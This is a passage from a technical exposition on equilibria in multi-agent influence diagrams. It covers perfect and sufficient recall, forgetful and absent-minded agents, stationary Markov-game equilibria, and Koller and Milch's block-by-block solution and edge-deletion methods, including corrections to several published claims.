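With perfect recall, existence follows from Nash's theorem by translation. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that an agent with perfect recall can reproduce any mixed policy with a behavioural one, and Hammond and colleagues prove the version for MAIDs. At its $k$-th decision, the agent chooses $d_k$ with probability

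$$\frac{\mu^i(\text{policies that choose } d_1, \dots, d_k \text{ given what the agent observed})}{\mu^i(\text{policies that choose } d_1, \dots, d_{k-1} \text{ given what the agent observed})}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches that situation and the rule there can be anything. Multiplying the probabilities for successive decisions cancels each numerator with the next denominator, leaving the probability that the mixed policy gave to the whole sequence of actions. Translating every agent's part of a mixed equilibrium in this way gives a behavioural equilibrium with the same payoffs.

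Perfect recall implies sufficient recall. Suppose an agent remembers an earlier decision $D_j$ when it makes $D_k$. Any path from the extra parent $\hat{D}_j$ must start with $\hat{D}_j \to D_j$. Observing $D_j$ blocks the path if it leaves $D_j$ along an outgoing arrow, and observing a parent of $D_j$ blocks the path if it leaves through that parent. So $D_k$ never relies on $D_j$, and a cycle is impossible.

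An agent can have sufficient recall without perfect recall, as Hammond and colleagues show with a single-agent example. In a version of it, the agent sees a coin toss and sets a switch. It then sets a second switch, seeing the first but having forgotten the coin toss. The payoff depends only on the switches. The first decision relies on the second, but the second doesn't rely on the first, so the agent has sufficient recall.

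Kuhn's translation fails here. Suppose the agent mixes equally between two plans. Under one, it puts the first switch up only on heads and then sets the second to match. Under the other, it always puts the first switch up and the second down. If the coin lands heads, the first switch is always up, and the second is up half the time. If it lands tails and the first switch is up, the second is always down. A behavioural policy can't reproduce this difference, since the agent sees the same thing at the second switch in both cases. Existence under sufficient recall therefore needs a different proof.

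### Why sufficient recall is enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that one can solve the game block by block, and that with sufficient recall each step adds at most one new decision for each agent. The second claim isn't true in general. Suppose a burglar chooses a street and then, remembering the street, a house. A guard who sees neither choice decides where to patrol. The choice of street relies on the choice of house, the choice of house relies on the guard's decision, and the guard's decision relies on the choice of street. All three decisions are therefore in the same block, and the burglar makes two of them despite having perfect recall.

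The theorem is still true. The proof below uses both Milch and Koller's result about policies that give every action positive probability and their backward argument over one agent's decisions.

We can treat each decision as if a separate player made it, with the same payoff as the agent it belongs to. Expected utility is linear in the rule at any single decision $D$, because that rule appears only once in the product that gives the probability of an outcome. The best rules at $D$ therefore form a convex set, and by Kakutani's theorem there is a profile in which every rule is optimal given all the others.

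As the game with two switches showed, this isn't yet a Nash equilibrium, because an agent might gain by changing several rules at once, even with perfect recall. Suppose a lone agent can stop and take 1, or continue and then open a left door worth 2 or a right door worth 0. Its policy is to stop, but to open the right door if it ever continues. Changing only the first choice reduces the payoff to 0, and changing only the second leaves it at 1 because the agent never reaches the doors. Changing both raises it to 2.

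This problem disappears if agents are forced to make small errors, so that every decision rule gives every action at least a small probability $\varepsilon > 0$ in every context. The permitted rules still form a closed, bounded and convex set, so there is a profile $\boldsymbol{\pi}^\varepsilon$ in which each rule is optimal among the permitted ones, given the other rules in the profile. Every context that could arise under some profile now arises with positive probability.

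An optimal permitted rule at $D$ gives the minimum probability $\varepsilon$ to every action that doesn't maximise the agent's expected payoff in the current context, and shares the remaining probability among those that do. The set of maximising actions depends only on the rules at decisions that $D$ relies on, so the same permitted rule stays optimal if other rules change.

Now use the assumption that agent $i$'s own relevance graph has no cycle. List the agent's decisions as $D_1, \dots, D_m$ so that each relies only on decisions earlier in the list. (This is an order of reliance, and it may be the reverse of the order in time.) Write $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ for the agent's rules in $\boldsymbol{\pi}^\varepsilon$ and let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ be any other permitted policy. Keep the other agents' policies fixed and replace the rules one at a time:

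$$(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_m) \to (\pi_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_m) \to (\pi_1, \pi_2, \sigma_3, \dots, \sigma_m) \to \cdots \to (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m).$$

No replacement can lower the agent's expected utility. The rule $\pi_k$ is optimal when the earlier rules in the list are $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{k-1}$ and the later ones are $\pi_{k+1}, \dots, \pi_m$. Since $D_k$ doesn't rely on any later decision in the list, $\pi_k$ is still optimal when the later rules are $\sigma_{k+1}, \dots, \sigma_m$. The agent therefore does at least as well with its policy in $\boldsymbol{\pi}^\varepsilon$ as with any other permitted policy.

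This step fails in the original two-switch game. "Down" is optimal at one switch only if the other is also down, so if both are up, changing the first to "down" cuts the payoff from 2 to 0.

The last step lets $\varepsilon$ go to zero. The profiles $\boldsymbol{\pi}^\varepsilon$ lie in a closed and bounded set, so some sequence of them converges to a profile $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Take any policy $\sigma^i$, permitted or not, and approximate it by permitted policies $\sigma^{i,\varepsilon}$ that converge to it. For every $\varepsilon$ in the sequence,

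$$EU^i(\boldsymbol{\pi}^\varepsilon) \geq EU^i(\sigma^{i,\varepsilon}, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i,\varepsilon}),$$

and since expected utility is continuous, the inequality also holds in the limit. No agent can gain by leaving $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

With forced errors, the agent with the two doors sometimes reaches them, so it opens the left one as often as it can. Continuing is then worth $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, the limit is that the agent continues and opens the left door.

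### Matching pennies with a forgetful player

Fox and colleagues use a variation on matching pennies to show what can go wrong without sufficient recall. Alice chooses heads or tails. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices agree, Alice wins 1 from Bob when their pennies match, and he wins 1 from her when they differ. If his choices disagree, he forfeits and loses 1. Each of Bob's decisions relies on the other.

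Let $\alpha$ be the probability that Alice plays heads. Bob's expected payoff is $1 - 2\alpha$ if he chooses heads twice, $2\alpha - 1$ if he chooses tails twice, and $-1$ if his choices disagree. A behavioural policy gives him a weighted average of these three numbers.

- If $\alpha > 1/2$, Bob has a single best reply, which is tails both times. Alice then does better to play tails with certainty, so this isn't an equilibrium.
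- If $\alpha < 1/2$, his only best reply is heads both times, and Alice does better to play heads with certainty.
- If $\alpha = 1/2$, he gets 0 from either consistent policy and less from any policy that risks a forfeit. So he must choose heads twice or tails twice with certainty. Either way, Alice can match him and win 1 instead of 0.

The game therefore has no behavioural equilibrium. When Alice randomises evenly, Bob has only two best replies, and no policy between them is a best reply. For example, if he randomises evenly at both decisions, his choices disagree half the time and his expected payoff is −0.5.

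There is no close approximate equilibrium in behavioural policies either. The most Bob can guarantee when Alice replies to his policy is −0.5, by randomising evenly at both decisions. When he can reply to her policy instead, the least she can hold him to is 0. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, these two values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Here they differ by 1/2, so in every behavioural profile Alice or Bob can gain at least 1/4 by deviating.

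A mixed policy lets Bob toss one coin before submitting his choice and then play heads both times or tails both times. If Alice also plays heads with probability 1/2, both expect a payoff of 0, and this is the only mixed equilibrium. Alice can't do better because Bob is equally likely to show either side, and Bob can't do better because no policy earns him more than 0 when Alice plays both sides with equal probability.

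A mixed policy may not be a realistic solution, however, because it amounts to adding a variable, the coin, that Bob observes at both decisions. If he can remember a coin toss, it is hard to see why he can't remember his own move. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed policies out of their analysis for this reason. Mixed policies can also be much larger than behavioural ones, because they need a probability for every deterministic policy, and a plot owner in the road game has trillions of those.

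Milch and Koller's forgetful film star has the same problem as Bob. The star wants to avoid the robot on the first night and gets some utility from returning to the same restaurant a week later, but by then has forgotten the first choice. Milch and Koller say that this game has one equilibrium, in which the star and the robot choose at random every time. But if the robot chooses at random, the star could do better by always going to the same restaurant, which is just as likely to avoid the robot and guarantees the utility from returning. Each decision in the random profile is optimal only when the others are held fixed, and the game has no behavioural equilibrium.

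### Absent-mindedness

Bob knows whether he is submitting his choice or confirming it, even though he has forgotten what he submitted. Fox and colleagues call such an agent forgetful. They call an agent absent-minded if it can't tell whether it has already made a decision. An absent-minded agent must therefore use the same decision rule at both points. In the mechanised graph, that rule has arrows to both decisions, and each arrow stands for a separate random draw.

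The standard example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, from 1997. A driver passes two exits that look identical and can't remember at either whether there was an earlier one. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4 and driving past both pays 1. If the driver exits with probability $e$ whenever an exit appears, the expected payoff is

$$0 \cdot e + 4(1-e)e + (1-e)^2 = 1 + 2e - 3e^2.$$

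The best choice is $e = 1/3$, which gives 4/3. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1.

Randomising never helps a merely forgetful agent if the other agents' policies are fixed. Expected utility is linear in each of its decision rules, so the agent can make the rules deterministic one at a time without lowering its expected utility. The absent-minded driver's single rule applies at both exits, so expected utility is quadratic in that rule. A mixed policy doesn't help the driver, because it only randomises once, before the journey, between always exiting and never exiting. The guarantee of a mixed equilibrium is therefore less informative about absent-minded agents. The driver's mixed equilibrium is never to exit, which gives an expected utility of 1, although randomising at each exit could give 4/3.

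Fox and colleagues note that the definition of sufficient recall implicitly assumes that each decision has its own rule. The absent-minded driver has only one rule, so a graph of the driver's rules has one node and no cycle. If the definition allowed shared rules, the driver would therefore have sufficient recall, but the existence proof would fail because expected utility would no longer be linear in each rule.

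Fox and colleagues show that an equilibrium can also fail to exist. In their version of matching pennies, Bob's penny starts heads up and he decides whether to turn it over. If he still sees heads, he can't remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again. If he keeps the coin heads up at first and then turns it, he incurs a penalty, which Alice receives. Otherwise the usual rules apply. Fox and colleagues set the penalty at 2 when they describe the game, but their proof uses 1 in one place and 10 in another.

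The size doesn't matter as long as the penalty is positive. Call it $c$, let Alice play heads with probability $\alpha$, and let Bob turn the coin with probability $t$ each time he decides. His expected payoff is

$$t\,(2\alpha - 1) + (1-t)^2\,(1 - 2\alpha) - t(1-t)\,c.$$

This is a weighted average of his payoffs from tails, heads and the penalty. If $\alpha > 1/2$, his only best reply is to turn the coin with certainty, and if $\alpha < 1/2$, his only best reply is to keep it with certainty. If $\alpha = 1/2$, both are best replies, and turning the coin with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is worse because it risks the penalty. Alice can exploit him in every case, just as she exploits the forgetful Bob.

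Fox and colleagues also count a penalty in their proof whenever two draws from Bob's rule differ, even if the first draw was to turn the coin. With $\alpha = t = 1/2$, this makes Bob's payoff $-c/2$ instead of $-c/4$, which doesn't change the conclusion either.

### When forgetful agents still have an equilibrium

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues point out that designers can deliberately give AI agents imperfect recall, for example to protect private information or to simplify a large game. Poker programs have used it to simplify the game. A team whose members can't communicate also resembles a single forgetful agent, since each member acts without knowing what the others have seen or done.

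An equilibrium can exist without sufficient recall. Tewolde and colleagues note that a single agent always has an optimal behavioural policy, even if it is forgetful or absent-minded, because its expected utility is a polynomial on a closed and bounded set and therefore has a maximum. The same reasoning applies to several agents who all share one utility function. A profile that maximises this function is an equilibrium, because any agent that gained by deviating would raise the shared utility above its maximum. The original game with two switches has a cycle among one agent's decisions, but putting both switches up is still an equilibrium.

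An equilibrium can also exist when the agents' interests conflict. In the full version of Milch and Koller's game, the star knows on both nights which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't. Each restaurant is equally likely to be the sponsor. The star's two decisions still rely on each other, so the game lacks sufficient recall. But it has a behavioural equilibrium in which the star goes to the sponsor's restaurant both times and the robot chooses at random. Because the sponsor is random and only the star knows it, the star can choose the same restaurant on both nights without the robot being able to predict which one.

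Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on who counts as an agent. Suppose one employee of Bob's submits his choice, another confirms it, and both want Bob to win. If they count as two agents, each has a single decision and the game has sufficient recall. It then has an equilibrium in which all three agents randomise evenly, with an expected payoff of −0.5 for Bob's side. Neither employee can improve on this alone, because the other's random choice disagrees with theirs half the time whatever they do. If the two employees count as one forgetful agent, that agent can change both decision rules at once, which removes the equilibrium.

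These examples show that a game with a cycle among an agent's own decisions may lack an equilibrium, but does not always. With imperfect recall, determining whether a particular game has an equilibrium can be computationally hard.

### Memoryless policies in Markov games

In a Markov game, agents observe the current state of their environment at each step and simultaneously choose actions. The state and actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Researchers often restrict agents to memoryless stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step and depend only on the current state. Fox and colleagues point out that such agents are absent-minded in the formal sense, because all of an agent's decisions share one rule. They report that an equilibrium can therefore fail to exist in games without a last step.

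Whether an equilibrium must exist depends on how the agents add up their rewards. In a discounted game, a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\delta^t$ times as much as one today, for some $\delta$ below 1. Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved separately in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies.

Sharing a rule does not prevent an equilibrium here because the agents observe the state. If the others' stationary policies are fixed, the best expected return an agent can get from a given state onwards does not depend on when it reaches that state. A stationary policy is optimal from every state exactly when, in each state, it uses only actions that maximise the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. An average of two such policies has the same property, so these policies form a convex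 set and Kakutani's theorem applies. The argument fails for the absent-minded driver because the two exits are different states that look the same. It also fails if there is a fixed last step, since the best action in a state may then depend on how many steps remain.

If the agents care about their long-run average reward, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Dean Gillette's Big Match (1957) is an example. Each day a hider picks 0 or 1 and a guesser tries to guess the number, winning 1 from the hider if correct and nothing if wrong. The game continues normally while the guesser says 0, but the first time the guesser says 1, that day's result repeats forever.

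Let the guesser say 1 with probability $x$ each day, and let the hider pick 1 with probability $y$. If $x = 0$, the guesser's average reward is $1 - y$, so the hider should always pick 1, but then the guesser would do better to say 1. If $x > 0$, the guesser eventually says 1 and the average reward is $y$, so the hider should always pick 0, but then the guesser would do better never to say 1. So no pair of stationary policies is an equilibrium.

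With discounting, the same game has a stationary equilibrium with

$$y = \tfrac12, \qquad x = \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

The guesser says 1 with probability 1/11 when $\delta = 0.9$ and 1/101 when $\delta = 0.99$. This probability goes to 0 as $\delta$ approaches 1, but $x = 0$ isn't part of an equilibrium under the average reward. The average reward jumps from $y$ to $1 - y$ when $x$ reaches 0, so expected utility isn't continuous and the closed-graph condition in Kakutani's theorem fails.

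Fox and colleagues attribute the missing equilibria in infinite games to absent-mindedness and say that an equilibrium would be guaranteed if agents could use a different rule at each step. That holds for discounted games and for games with a fixed last step, but not for the Big Match. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that a guesser who remembers the whole history can guarantee any average below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself, while the hider can hold the guesser to 1/2. The game therefore has no exact equilibrium even when both players remember everything.

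## How does the relevance graph let a game be solved in pieces?

The blocks of a relevance graph never rely on each other in a circle, so at least one block relies on nothing outside itself. We can settle its decisions without knowing how anyone behaves in the rest of the game. We can then settle the other blocks one at a time, in an order where each relies only on decisions already settled. Koller and Milch use this order to find a Nash equilibrium of a large game by solving a series of smaller ones.

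### The block-by-block procedure

1. Draw the relevance graph with the s-reachability test and find its blocks.
2. Number the blocks $C_1, \dots, C_m$ so that no block relies on a later one.
3. Give every decision a temporary rule under which every action has positive probability in every context.
4. Take the blocks in order. At block $C_k$, turn every decision outside the block into a chance variable that follows its current rule, which is final for earlier blocks and temporary for later ones. Only the decisions in $C_k$ are still open. Find a Nash equilibrium of this smaller game and make its rules the final rules for $C_k$.
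5. After the last block, put the final rules together into one policy profile.

In step 4, Koller and Milch convert the smaller game to a game tree and pass it to a standard solver.

Because no decision in $C_k$ relies on a later block, the temporary rules can't change which action is best in a context. They can change whether the context ever arises, however, so they have to give every action positive probability. In the earlier example, a lone agent can stop for 1 or continue to two doors, the left worth 2 and the right worth 0. The procedure solves the choice of door first, because the decision to stop or continue relies on it. If the temporary rule for that other decision is always to stop, the agent never reaches the doors, so all rules for choosing a door are equally good and the solver may return "open the right door". Given that rule, stopping is best, and the procedure ends with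 a payoff of 1 when 2 was available. If the temporary rule gives continuing any positive probability, the only optimal rule is to open the left door, and the procedure ends with 2.

Converting to a game tree also requires the probabilities of chance variables given what has happened so far, and these are undefined after an action with probability zero.

### Why the result is an equilibrium

Koller and Milch prove that the procedure returns a Nash equilibrium if every agent has perfect recall. The proof below shows that if such an agent can't gain by changing its rules in any single block, it can't gain by changing them in several blocks at once either.

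First, changes in later blocks don't disturb the answer for an earlier one. Suppose agent $i$ has decisions in $C_k$, and let $D$ be the earliest of them in time. At its later decisions in the block, the agent remembers what it saw and did at $D$. It can therefore make a separate plan for each context at $D$, covering its action there and everything it will do later in the block. In context $\mathbf{pa}_D$, the agent wants a plan that maximises

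$$\sum_{U \in \boldsymbol{U}^i \cap \mathbf{Desc}_D} \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, \text{plan}\right].$$

This sum depends only on the rules at decisions that $D$ relies on, all of which are in $C_k$ or an earlier block. So the rules in later blocks don't affect which plan is best in a given context.

When the procedure solved $C_k$, the later blocks had their temporary rules. The agent's final rules for $C_k$ must follow a best plan in every context at $D$ that had positive probability at the time, since otherwise the agent could have gained by switching plans in that context. Replacing the temporary rules with any others may make some of these contexts impossible, but it can't make new ones possible, because the temporary rules gave every action positive probability. The agent's rules for $C_k$ therefore remain optimal whatever rules the later blocks use, as long as the earlier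 blocks and the other agents in $C_k$ keep their final rules.

Now let $\pi_k$ be the agent's final rules in $C_k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be its rules there under some other policy. Keep all the other agents at their final rules and replace the agent's rules one block at a time:

$$(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_m) \to (\pi_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_m) \to \cdots \to (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m).$$

At the $k$-th replacement, all earlier blocks have their final rules, so $\pi_k$ is optimal whatever the agent does in later blocks. No replacement lowers the agent's expected utility, so the final policy is at least as good as the one it started from. Therefore no agent can gain by deviating, and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

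The symposium version of Koller and Milch's paper proves the theorem differently, using a lemma that if an agent with perfect recall can't gain by changing any single rule, it can't gain by changing several. The example of the agent with the two doors shows that the lemma is false as stated. It holds if each rule is best in every context, including those that never arise. The error comes from that version's definition of strategic relevance, which lacks the clause about contexts with zero probability. The theorem still holds because the procedure starts with rules that allow every action.

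Perfect recall also ensures that each smaller game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies. In the version of matching pennies where Bob forgets what he submitted, his two decisions and Alice's form a single block with no such equilibrium, so step 4 cannot find one.

### When the relevance graph has no cycle

If the relevance graph has no cycles, every block is a single decision, and step 4 only chooses a best action in each context. This requires no randomisation, so the procedure produces the deterministic equilibrium that sufficient information guarantees.

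This procedure is a form of backward induction, the standard method for games in which everybody sees every move. Standard backward induction works from the last move to the first, but this procedure follows the order of reliance, so it also works for some games with hidden information, such as the poisoned tree game.

Suppose that in that game, poisoning the tree raises its probability of getting sick from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers Alice's payoff by 0.2. A sick tree dies with probability 0.8, or 0.3 if a doctor treats it, and a healthy tree always survives. Hiring a doctor costs Bob 1, and he loses 5 if the tree dies. Net of its cost, a patio is worth 4 to Alice if the tree dies and −1 if it lives.

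1. Bob's decision relies on no other. If the tree is sick, he expects $-5 \cdot 0.8 = -4$ without a doctor and $-1 - 5 \cdot 0.3 = -2.5$ with one. If it is healthy, a doctor is a waste of money. He therefore calls a doctor exactly when the tree is sick.
2. Alice's patio decision comes next. Given Bob's rule, a doctor's visit tells her that the tree is sick, so a patio is worth $0.3 \cdot 4 - 0.7 \cdot 1 = 0.5$. If no doctor comes, the tree is healthy and a patio is worth −1. She builds exactly when she sees a doctor.
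3. Alice's poisoning decision comes last, although it is the first move of the game. Poisoning the tree gives her $0.9 \cdot 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.25$, and leaving it alone gives her $0.1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.05$. So she poisons it.

If two actions are equally good, the procedure can pick either, and different picks may lead to different equilibria. Hammond and colleagues implement a version in PyCID, an open-source Python library, that follows every way of breaking ties, but even this version doesn't find every Nash equilibrium. Their game with two taxis has three deterministic equilibria, and the software returns only one. In each of the other two, the second taxi would stop at the same hotel as the first if the first deviated from its equilibrium choice. That would be a mistake, but it doesn't lower the second taxi's expected payoff because the situation never arises. The procedure never returns these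 equilibria because it optimises the second taxi's rule for both of the first taxi's possible choices.

### The road game

In the road game, each block is a pair of facing plots. The owners build from north to south, but the procedure solves the blocks from south to north. Once the decision rules for the southernmost pair are final, the owners of the next pair can predict what will be built to their south, and the same step repeats for each pair further north.

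With four plots, the game tree has 6,561 leaves, but the strategic form (the payoff matrix over deterministic policies) is far larger. The two northern owners see only their own private fact, so each has $3^3$ policies, against $3^{27}$ for each of the other two. The matrix therefore has

$$(3^3)^2 \cdot (3^{27})^2 = 3^{60} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{28}$$

entries. (Koller and Milch print $4.7 \times 10^{27}$, but their own formula gives the larger number.)

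The tree for a single block branches on at most six variables: the two owners' private facts, the two buildings immediately to the north and the two decisions. It has $3^6 = 729$ leaves, or 81 for the northernmost pair, however long the road is. A road with 34 plots needs seventeen of these trees, with 11,745 leaves in all, while the tree for the whole game has $3^{68}$ leaves, or about $2.8 \times 10^{32}$. In 2001, Koller and Milch solved the game with 34 plots in about 1 hour and 21 minutes, using the game solver Gambit on each block. They found that the running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

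### When one block contains everything

Hammond and colleagues note that solving a game this way never takes more computation than solving the equivalent game tree. But the tree for a block grows exponentially with the number of decisions in the block and the number of variables the agents observe there. If one block contains every decision, as in the hiring game, the procedure saves nothing, because the solver receives the whole game in step 4. Koller and Milch said the most pressing algorithmic question was whether one could exploit independence inside a block.

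Within a block, the relevance graph shows that the firm needs to know something about the worker's rule, but not how much. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) treat two policies of the other players as equivalent if they have exactly the same best replies. An agent then needs to know only which equivalence class the others' policy belongs to.

In the hiring game, let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that a hard-working and a lazy worker get a degree. The firm should hire degree-holders if $2a - 3b$ is above 0 and applicants without degrees if it is below −1. The worker's infinitely many rules therefore fall into five classes, according to whether $2a - 3b$ is above 0, equal to 0, between 0 and −1, equal to −1 or below −1. Lauffer and colleagues find these classes from the payoffs, so they don't need a diagram. Their algorithms cover games in which all the players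 share one payoff, although the definition applies to other games too.

### Observations that an agent can ignore

Even a small block can be hard to solve if the agents observe too much. Milch and Koller consider a road game in which each owner can see every building to the north, not just the nearest two. The blocks are still pairs of facing plots, but an owner in the $k$-th row sees $2(k-1)$ buildings and one private fact, and so faces $3^{2k-1}$ possible contexts, or about $5.6 \times 10^{15}$ in the seventeenth row.

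Most of this information looks useless, and deleting its information edges would make the game much smaller. But deleting an edge also removes some of an agent's possible deviations, so a profile could be an equilibrium of the reduced game only because the agent no longer has a better policy available. Milch and Koller call a reduction safe if every Nash equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, whatever the probabilities and payoffs.

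They call a set $\boldsymbol{X}$ of observations ignorable at a decision $D$ if, whatever the parameters and the other rules, the agent has an optimal rule at $D$ that takes no account of $\boldsymbol{X}$. This is true exactly when

$$\boldsymbol{X} \perp \boldsymbol{U}^i \cap \mathbf{Desc}_D \mid D, \mathbf{Pa}_D \setminus \boldsymbol{X},$$

that is, when $\boldsymbol{X}$ carries no information about the payoffs that the agent can still affect, given its action and its remaining observations. Every decision has a single largest ignorable set, and one search of the graph finds it.

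One method is to delete the ignorable edges at one decision, then at another, until no decision has any left. People already used it for problems with a single decision-maker, and Milch and Koller show that it is also safe with several agents who have sufficient recall (no cycle among any one agent's own decisions). But it can stop too early.

Suppose the film star and the robot can both see which of the two restaurants has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. The star still can't ignore the sign, because the robot might go wherever the sign is prettier, and then the star should go to the other restaurant. The robot can't ignore it either, for the same kind of reason. Neither edge is ignorable while the other is there, so the method deletes nothing. Deleting both would be safe, however, since an agent gains nothing by looking at the sign if the other agent doesn't.

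The same problem arises in the extended road game. Owners who face each other see the same buildings to the north, and each wants to predict what the other will do, so neither can ignore a distant building unless the other does.

### Deleting every edge and adding some back

Milch and Koller's solution is to start with no information edges at all:

1. Delete every information edge in the diagram.
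2. Pick a decision and give it back all its missing observations at once. Find the ones that are ignorable in the resulting diagram, delete those again and keep the rest.
3. Repeat step 2 for all the decisions until a full pass adds nothing.

With the prettier sign, the method stops immediately, because the sign is useless to each agent while the other can't see it.

In the extended road game, suppose the method goes from north to south and considers the western owner in each row before the eastern one. Every owner gets back their own private fact. The western owner in row 2 also gets back the building directly to the north, but not the one to the north-east, which does not yet affect anything that owner cares about. The eastern owner in row 2 gets back both buildings in row 1, the one directly to the north because it matters to that owner directly, and the other because it helps to predict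 what the western owner will do. On the second pass, the western owner gets back the north-eastern building too, since the eastern owner now responds to it. The third pass changes nothing.

No owner ends up observing a building more than one row away. Such a building would be worth observing if it were the owner's only source of information about the nearer ones, so step 2 restores all the observations together instead of testing them one by one. Each owner then has at most three observations and 27 contexts, as in the original road game.

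If agents have sufficient recall, an equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose instead that some agent could gain by deviating from it in the original game. With sufficient recall, the agent can construct a best reply one decision at a time, starting with decisions that don't rely on any of its others. Each decision has an optimal rule that ignores the deleted observations, because otherwise the method would have restored some of them. The agent can use a best reply built from these rules in the reduced game too, so it could also gain by deviating there. This contradicts the assumption that the profile is an equilibrium of the reduced game.

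The relevance graph saves work here too, because it lets the method finish one block before moving to the next. Changing what an agent observes at one decision can't affect which observations can be ignored at decisions that don't rely on it. If the graph has no cycles, a single pass is enough and gives the same result as step-by-step deletion, so the new method helps only when some decisions rely on each other in a cycle. Milch and Koller also prove that the reduced diagram's relevance graph has no arrows that the original lacks, so the blocks never grow.

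### What can go wrong when agents forget

Milch and Koller use the example of a forgetful film star to explain why they assume sufficient recall. On both nights, the star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning baseball team. The method deletes the edges from the sponsor to the star's two decisions and never restores them, because knowing the sponsor on one night doesn't help if the star ignores it on the other.

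The reduction is unsafe because it removes the equilibrium based on the sponsor, leaving the star and the robot with none. The paper also concludes that the reduction is unsafe, but its reason is that random choices by everybody are an equilibrium of the reduced game and not of the original. That reason is wrong because the reduced game has no behavioural equilibrium.

A simpler example shows that a reduction can be unsafe in their sense. A lone agent sees a coin toss and writes "heads" or "tails" on a note. Later it sees the note but has forgotten the toss, and it wins 1 if it correctly says how the coin landed. Once the method has deleted both information edges, seeing the coin is useless because the agent won't read the note, and reading the note is useless because the agent wrote it without seeing the coin. The method therefore restores neither edge. Always saying "heads" is then optimal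 and wins half the time. In the original game, the agent can win every time by changing both decision rules, so always saying "heads" is not an equilibrium there. Each decision relies on the other, which sufficient recall rules out.

### Losing the best equilibrium

A safe reduction can lose some of a game's equilibria, though it doesn't create false ones. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, the star no longer minds the robot and just wants to eat at the restaurant with the better food. Only the robot knows which one that is, and all it wants is to eat where the star does. The star sees where the robot goes before choosing.

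In the best equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. If each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one and each agent gets 1 for achieving its goal, both get 1.

Step-by-step deletion removes this equilibrium. The quality of the food is ignorable for the robot, because the robot doesn't care about food and the star can't see which restaurant is better. Once the edge from food quality to the robot's decision is deleted, the robot's choice gives the star no information, so the star can ignore it. The star then has to guess, and gets 1/2. The robot can still get 1 if the star's choice is predictable, but never more.

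Under the definition, whether information is ignorable depends only on whether the agent who ignores it would lose anything. The robot would lose nothing as long as the star kept following. But if the robot stopped choosing the better restaurant, the star would have no reason to follow. Milch and Koller suggest considering whether anyone would care if the agent ignored the information, but they leave the formal definition to future work.

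Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, simplify games further by also removing decisions that don't matter to the agent who makes them. They use a 2007 result by Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal, which lists four ways a decision can matter. The agent may affect its own payoff without relying on anyone else's decision, influence another agent by changing that agent's payoff, signal something it knows, or control what another agent finds out. If none of these is possible in the graph, Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm replaces the decision with a random draw. The algorithm alternates between replacing decisions and deleting ignorable edges, and it runs in polynomial time. The method assumes that agents don't base their actions on information irrelevant to their own payoffs.

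In Antos and Pfeffer's example, player A sees a card that is high, medium or low and tells B what it is, truthfully or not. Player C also sees the card and tries to guess what B will guess. B hears A's message, sees C's guess and then guesses the card. B and C each win \$10 for a correct guess, while A's payoff rises with B's guess, whatever the card is. All three decisions are in one block. Antos and Pfeffer count 27 leaves in the game tree, but the tree must also branch on the card because two players observe it, which gives 81. Their algorithm removes A's decision and all the information edges, which leaves two trees with 9 leaves each. With $n$ players like C, it leaves $n + 1$ such trees, while the original tree grows exponentially in $n$.

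This simplification, like the one in the restaurant game, loses an equilibrium of the original game. In that equilibrium, C names the true card and B copies C, so both win every time. In the simplified game, B has to guess without any information about the card, so B wins only a third of the time if the three cards are equally likely.

### Compressing information without losing equilibria

*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) studies when players in finite games with perfect recall can replace everything they remember with a shorter summary. It distinguishes two conditions on the summaries.

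Summaries are mutually sufficient if each player loses nothing by relying on a summary when all the others rely on theirs. Tang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium then exists in which everybody uses only the summaries, but other equilibria may disappear, as with Milch and Koller's reductions. In Tang and colleagues' example, Alice chooses 0 or 1, gains that amount and costs Bob the same amount. Bob sees her choice and then gives her either 1 or −1, at no cost to himself. If Bob ignores her choice, she chooses 1 and he loses 1. If he remembers it, there is also an equilibrium in which he rewards her for choosing 0 and punishes her for choosing 1. She then chooses 0, which gives her a total of 1 instead of 0, and Bob loses nothing.

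The stricter condition is unilateral sufficiency, under which a player's summary is good enough whether or not the others compress their information. Let $h^i$ be everything player $i$ remembers, $k^i$ the summary, $h^{-i}$ what the others remember and $x$ the state of the game. The condition is that

$$\Pr{}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x, h^i, h^{-i} \mid k^i) = F(h^i \mid k^i)\; \Phi(x, h^{-i} \mid k^i),$$

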